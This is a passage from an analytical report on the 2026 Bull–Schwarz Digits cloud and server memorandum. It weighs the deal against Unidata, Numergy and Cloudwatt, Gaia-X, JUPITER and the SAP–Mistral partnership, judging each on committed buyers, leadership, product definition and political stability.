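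Schwarz Digits could ask for exclusivity, but a broad version would require Bull to turn away French customers, and Bull's owner, the French state, would be unlikely to welcome that. Schwarz Digits would probably need to promise several years of large orders in return. Bull could more easily agree to a head start of six or twelve months on the jointly designed server. Even that lead might not last, because the partners want to follow open industry standards, and if they published the full design, another manufacturer could build the server for Scaleway.

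A reserved place in the factory's schedule would be worth more to STACKIT than exclusivity. Its rivals could still buy from Bull, but their orders could not delay STACKIT's racks. Without exclusivity, a public body choosing a cloud in 2028 might find the same Bull machine at STACKIT, Scaleway and Outscale, and choose among them based on price, contract terms and the software each company runs on it.

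## How did earlier Franco-German and French computing projects turn out?

France and Germany have backed several projects to reduce Europe's dependence on American computing, with mixed results. Unidata, a 1970s computer alliance, collapsed within two and a half years. Two French state-backed clouds, Numergy and Cloudwatt, attracted few customers. Gaia-X began as a plan to connect Europe's clouds and has mainly produced standards. The JUPITER supercomputer works. It is the only one of these projects that started with a public buyer and a contract for a specified machine, and Bull and Schwarz Digits have announced no such contract.

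### Unidata, 1973–75

Three European companies formed Unidata to compete with IBM, which held more than half of the computer market in France, Germany and Italy. Siemens had relied on the American company RCA for the technology in its large computers, but RCA left the business in 1971. The French company CII offered to take RCA's place, the Dutch company Philips asked to join, and the three announced their alliance in July 1973. The French and German governments both pushed for the alliance, according to *The European Enterprise as a "Fortress"* (Hilger, 2008).

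The partners planned to sell a family of computers that all ran the same software, so that a customer could move to a bigger machine without rewriting programs. Philips would make the two smallest models and CII the two largest, and Siemens and CII would share the middle of the range. By 1975 Siemens and Philips were selling their machines, but CII was behind schedule.

Committees from the three companies ran the alliance, and they worked slowly. The partners decided they needed a joint headquarters in Brussels, and CII asked the French government to support it. CII could hardly go ahead without the government, because it had grown out of the Plan Calcul, the computer programme that President de Gaulle's government launched in 1966. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a study based on the programme's archives, finds that the state became its funder, entrepreneur and customer, although officials had hoped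 to avoid this.

The French government was already considering merging CII with the American-controlled Honeywell-Bull. Supporters of the merger prevailed under Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, who became president in May 1974. The industry minister, Michel d'Ornano, announced the deal on 12 May 1975. Siemens and Philips no longer wanted a partner with such close ties to an American competitor. Philips then withdrew as well, and Unidata had ended by December.

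D'Ornano's reasons appear in a French Senate report on the 1976 budget. Customers rented computers more often than they bought them, so a manufacturer had to pay for the machines long before it earned the money back. The government believed only a company with at least 10% of the world market could afford this. It put the merged French company's share at 11% and said that even a fully integrated European industry would fall short. Cloud companies face the same problem today, since they buy servers and recover the cost over years of rental.

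People at the time disagreed about who had taken over whom. Time magazine described the deal as an American takeover of a French computer company, while the computer columnist Herb Grosch wrote that CII had bought control of Honeywell-Bull (Grosch, in *Checkup Time III*). Grosch was formally right, because a French holding company received 53% of the merged business. But a joint committee was to recommend which products the two sides should develop, and the side with the higher revenue would have the majority on it. Honeywell's own computer business was still the larger of the two in 1978, so Honeywell had a strong influence on the technology.

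The merger was also expensive. The Sénat's list includes 125 million francs for shares, 1.2 billion in operating subsidies, 765 million to cover CII's accounts until the merger took effect, and 250 million to finish its large computers. That makes 2.34 billion francs, roughly €2 billion in today's money, not counting another 4 billion francs of public orders. Some of this spending would have been necessary without the merger, because CII was in serious trouble.

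Grosch blamed Unidata's failure on the economic slump, Siemens' dominance of the alliance and the weakening of Gaullism. In recollections quoted on the French website Colidre, Jacques Stern, who later ran Bull, called Unidata a mad idea by people who knew nothing about business, but he was hardly neutral, having lobbied for the merger. The Sénat's committee thought French officials had concentrated on technology and neglected sales. France's change of course was the immediate cause of the collapse, but the slow committees and CII's delays had made the alliance easier to abandon.

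### Numergy and Cloudwatt, from 2012

Today's Bull descends from the company that France chose over Unidata, and in 2012 it took part in another state-backed project. The French government wanted to invest €150 million in a shared cloud, called Andromède, to lower computing costs for ministries and companies. The French technology groups it invited could not agree on a single project, so they split the money, according to France-IX's *A page is turning for the French sovereign cloud*. Orange and Thales founded Cloudwatt, and Bull and the telecoms company SFR founded Numergy.

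The state's €75 million bought a third of Cloudwatt, which implies total capital of €225 million. *L'Etat annonce l'acquisition par Orange de sa participation dans Cloudwatt* (Direction générale des entreprises, 2015) reports that Orange held 44.4% and Thales 22.2% when the state sold its stake in March 2015, which would have been €100 million and €50 million of the capital. France-IX reports the same investment in Numergy, so the two companies had combined capital of about €450 million, at least on paper.

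This money paid for two similar services, Numergy and Cloudwatt. Numergy rented out computing power and kept customers' data in France, according to Bryan, Garnier & Co's *Numericable-SFR completed the acquisition of stakes in Numergy*. Cloudwatt also sold computing power. Each company needed its own data centres and sales staff. They competed for the same French customers while Amazon, which could spread its costs over far more users, kept cutting prices.

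Cloudwatt had revenue of €2 million in 2014 and Numergy €6 million, according to Cloud Temple, a rival cloud company with an interest in making both look bad. These are the best available figures. The founders had promised combined sales of nearly €1 billion in 2017, so after about two years the two companies had reached less than 1% of the target. Most of Numergy's revenue came from SFR, its largest shareholder.

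When the state left Cloudwatt, it said it would continue to support Numergy. Seven months later, Numergy entered reorganisation proceedings, a French court-supervised process for companies that cannot pay their debts. Bull and Caisse des Dépôts, the public investment body that held the state's share, sold their stakes to Numericable-SFR, SFR's name after a merger (Franklin's *Four law firms line up on Numericable-SFR's acquisition*). Orange took on Cloudwatt's employees and closed the service in early 2020.

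Splitting the budget was a mistake, but a single company might have failed too, because the state had invested in the suppliers without committing its ministries to buy much from them. In 1975, by contrast, the state had promised the merged computer company that if public orders fell below the forecast, it would pay 55% of the shortfall to cover the company's fixed costs. The company survived, though the state nationalised it in 1982. Guaranteed orders can keep a manufacturer in business, but they can also delay the discovery that it has no other buyers.

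### Gaia-X, from 2019

Germany's economics minister, Peter Altmaier, presented Gaia-X in October 2019 at the annual Digital Summit, where Bull and Schwarz Digits announced their memorandum seven years later. France joined, and in June 2020 the two governments introduced 22 founding members, half from each country. One of them was Atos, which owned Bull at the time.

Gaia-X's founders wanted to connect existing European clouds through common rules rather than build a new cloud company. The rules were meant to let customers compare providers, combine their services and move data between them. But politicians often presented Gaia-X as a European competitor to Amazon and Microsoft, and many people expected a service they could buy.

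Gaia-X became an association in Brussels with several hundred members. It has published technical specifications, labels for cloud services and software that checks whether a provider's statements about itself meet the rules, but it still does not rent out servers. Some industries have used its ideas in their own data exchanges, including Catena-X, a network for carmakers and their suppliers. The German economics ministry alone promised more than €100 million for pilot projects.

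The association also admitted Amazon, Microsoft and Google, although only companies with European headquarters could sit on its board. Scaleway, one of the French founders, announced in November 2021 that it would leave, and complained about the influence of the large foreign companies. Supporters reasonably argued that customers could move from Amazon to a European cloud more easily if Amazon followed the same technical rules. That argument works for a standards body, but it fit poorly with a project that politicians had promoted as a way to reduce American dominance.

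Gaia-X failed for several reasons, though some of its members would dispute that it failed. Its main problem was that hundreds of organisations could agree on rules without anyone having to build, pay for or use a service.

### JUPITER, from 2022

JUPITER, Europe's first exascale computer, had a buyer before its manufacturer was selected. In 2022 EuroHPC chose the Jülich research centre in western Germany to host it. The budget is €500 million, including six years of operation. EuroHPC pays half, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia pay a quarter each.

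EuroHPC invited bids for a machine that had to reach a set speed and run scientific programs chosen in advance. In October 2023 it signed a €273 million contract with ParTec, a Munich software company, and Bull's business, which still belonged to Atos and used the name Eviden. According to Begeek's copy of Bull's October 2026 release, the Angers factory contributed to the machine.

JUPITER has about 24,000 NVIDIA GH200 chips, each of which combines an accelerator with a conventional processor. They fill about 125 of Bull's liquid-cooled racks. At its old rate of six racks a month, the Angers factory would have needed 21 months to complete this one order. That is close to the 20 months between the contract and June 2025, when JUPITER first appeared in the TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers.

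Chancellor Friedrich Merz inaugurated the JUPITER supercomputer in September 2025. Two months later it reached one exaflop, or a quintillion calculations a second, in the TOP500's standard test and ranked fourth in the world, behind three American machines. Its rank may have changed in the two lists due since then.

JUPITER also had delays. Jülich originally expected installation to start in 2023, and a smaller section with European processors from SiPearl was not ready for the inauguration. The chip delay did little harm because the buyers had accepted American accelerators for the main section. JUPITER is therefore good evidence that Bull can deliver a large system, but it did not end Europe's dependence on American chips.

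### What was different about JUPITER?

The table compares the projects on four conditions that could explain their results, and adds the 2026 agreement.

| Project | Committed buyer | One party in charge | Defined product | Stable politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unidata | Partly, through French public orders for CII | No | Yes | No |
| Numergy and Cloudwatt | No | Yes in each company, no for the programme | Yes | Partly |
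| Gaia-X | No | No | No | Mostly |
| JUPITER | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed after the contract |
| Bull and Schwarz Digits | Not yet | Not disclosed | Only the AI platform | For now |

A defined product and clear leadership were not enough for these projects to succeed. Unidata had its family of computers, and customers could easily understand what Numergy and Cloudwatt sold. Orange and SFR each led one of the two cloud companies.

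The clearest difference is the committed buyer. EuroHPC and its German partners needed the computer for research, had the money and could hold the suppliers to a contract. This also helped with the other conditions, because a buyer has to decide what it wants before inviting bids, and a contract makes someone responsible for delivery.

It also made the project less dependent on politics. The German coalition that had helped fund JUPITER collapsed in November 2024, a year after EuroHPC signed the contract, and Merz's new government opened the finished machine. By contrast, when the French government changed in 1974, the Unidata partners were still working out how to run their alliance.

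### Does the 2026 agreement pass?

#### A committed buyer

Schwarz Digits is in a much better position than Numergy was because its sister companies Lidl and Kaufland could use Bull's servers to forecast sales or plan deliveries, even if no bank or ministry rented them. Schwarz has not announced an order, however.

Numergy's experience with SFR shows that sales to an owner can bring in revenue without proving that anyone else wants the service. Schwarz's internal demand is far larger than SFR's was, so it could support the project for its first few years. To judge the project after that, outsiders would need to know how much of the new computing capacity goes to customers who could have chosen another cloud.

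Governments could also help by buying from European providers. heise's *Sovereignty Summit* reports that Merz wants the state to be their "anchor customer", a large early buyer that gives a supplier reliable revenue. The German contracts that STACKIT joined in 2026 do not guarantee it any sales, so the policy has not yet solved the problem that Numergy and Cloudwatt faced.

The 1975 merger terms suggest one way to share the risk. If Schwarz Digits reserved 60 racks a year from Bull at €4.1 million each but took only 40, the old French formula would require it to pay 55% of the €82 million shortfall, or about €45 million. A modern contract would need a much lower percentage, because most of a rack's price goes to the chip supplier and Bull could sell unused accelerators to someone else. At 10%, Schwarz Digits would owe €8.2 million. This would let Bull hire staff at less financial risk while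 leaving Schwarz Digits able to change its plans.

#### One party in charge

Bull and Schwarz Digits have not said who would make the final decisions. The simplest arrangement would be an ordinary purchase, in which Schwarz chooses the racks and Bull builds them. The companies would then need no joint headquarters and few committees, so they would avoid almost all of Unidata's management problems.

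Those problems are more likely in the plan to design servers together. Bull may want a design it can sell to many cloud providers, and Schwarz one that fits its own buildings. The partners could agree to let Schwarz decide the server's size, power and cooling, and Bull decide how to manufacture it. Otherwise, their engineers could spend a year on a compromise that suits neither company.

Each side also has alternatives, as CII did in 1975. Bull can sell to Scaleway or Outscale, and Schwarz can buy from Fujitsu or an American manufacturer. This makes it easier for either partner to leave. But a departure would do less damage than CII's did, because neither company needs the other to complete its existing products.

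#### A defined product

BullSequana AI is a finished product that STACKIT could offer without waiting for the rest of the plan. The announcement is less clear about the hardware. The French text refers to "rack-scale" AI production at the Angers factory, while the German text carried by APA-OTS refers only to "scalable" infrastructure. The French wording suggests that Bull means complete racks, perhaps including the NVIDIA NVL72, but it does not name a model.

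The agreement's longer list of aims, from SAP software to quantum computing, looks more like Gaia-X than JUPITER. Gaia-X's supporters could always point to another useful field where its rules might apply, which made it hard to tell when the project had succeeded. Bull and Schwarz Digits could avoid this problem by starting with a specific installation, such as ten racks at a named site, with a speed target and a date for the first outside customer.

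#### Stable politics

France and Germany currently agree on the general direction. BMDS's *Franco-German Joint paper on Digital Sovereignty* (2026) contains their common definition of the term, and they also plan a shared method for assessing Europe's critical digital dependencies. They differ on how strongly to favour European suppliers. At the Berlin summit in November 2025, President Emmanuel Macron said that buyers should choose a European product wherever one exists. Merz wanted sovereignty "where achievable" and did not want to exclude foreign companies that follow the rules.

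The French presidential election in April 2027 is a more specific risk. In 1975 a new French government could end Unidata because CII depended on government money. The next government will have even more power over Bull, because it will own the company outright. A signed order would offer some protection, as one did for JUPITER. The partners have only a few months to agree on one before the election.

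### SAP and Mistral as a present-day parallel

Another Franco-German partnership is about a year ahead of the one between Bull and Schwarz Digits. In November 2025 the French and German governments announced plans to work with SAP and Mistral AI, a French developer of language models. BMDS's *France and Germany Join Forces with Mistral AI and SAP SE* (2025) describes software for public administrations that would add AI to their accounting and planning systems, check invoices, help officials draft texts and guide citizens through forms. The partners also want to train staff and set up joint laboratories.

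This plan has two advantages over the memorandum. The governments that announced it could use the software themselves, so it has likely buyers from the start. It also has a timetable. The four parties promised to sign a binding framework agreement on management, scope and financing by mid-2026, and to introduce selected uses between 2026 and 2030.

The project could be harder to manage. Ministers from both countries are to chair a board that directs the work and coordinates what the companies contribute. This gives the project political support but also means an election or a dispute between the governments could slow it down. Bull and Schwarz Digits have no such board and can make commercial decisions faster.

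It is too early to call the partnership a success or a failure. The mid-2026 deadline has passed, but there is no confirmation here that the parties signed the agreement or that any public office uses the software. If they did sign on time, the contract would be a useful example for Bull and Schwarz Digits, especially if it commits the two governments to spend a minimum amount.

### How much can these cases prove?

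Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and JUPITER is the only clear success among them. It also had an easier task than the others, because a research centre does not have to make a profit from its supercomputer or persuade thousands of customers to leave Amazon. STACKIT's cloud service could lose money even if Bull delivered every rack it ordered to specification.

Airbus is a reason not to rely too heavily on the four conditions. France and Germany founded it in 1970, three years before Unidata. Several national companies fixed their shares of the work separately for each aircraft model, and one organisation handled sales. Airbus became a serious competitor to Boeing without any one company in control, so shared management can evidently work if the partners settle early who does what.

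The market has changed since these projects. Unidata's partners had to develop their own computers and software to compete with IBM's. Bull and Schwarz Digits can buy the same NVIDIA chips as their competitors and use open-source cloud software, so they have much less to develop themselves. Cloudwatt and Numergy started in 2012, when many companies were still unsure about using any cloud. European buyers now know the technology and have more reason to worry about American control, so customers should be easier to find.

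Bull's record is hard to interpret because its owners and size have changed often. It was under American control before the 1975 merger, independent of the state when it co-founded Numergy, and part of Atos when it won the JUPITER contract. It had 45,000 employees in the late 1980s, according to Bull's history, compared with about 3,000 now. JUPITER is the most relevant precedent for its engineering because Bull still has many of the same products and staff, including factory staff. There is no comparable precedent for how Bull will treat a German commercial customer now that the French state owns it.
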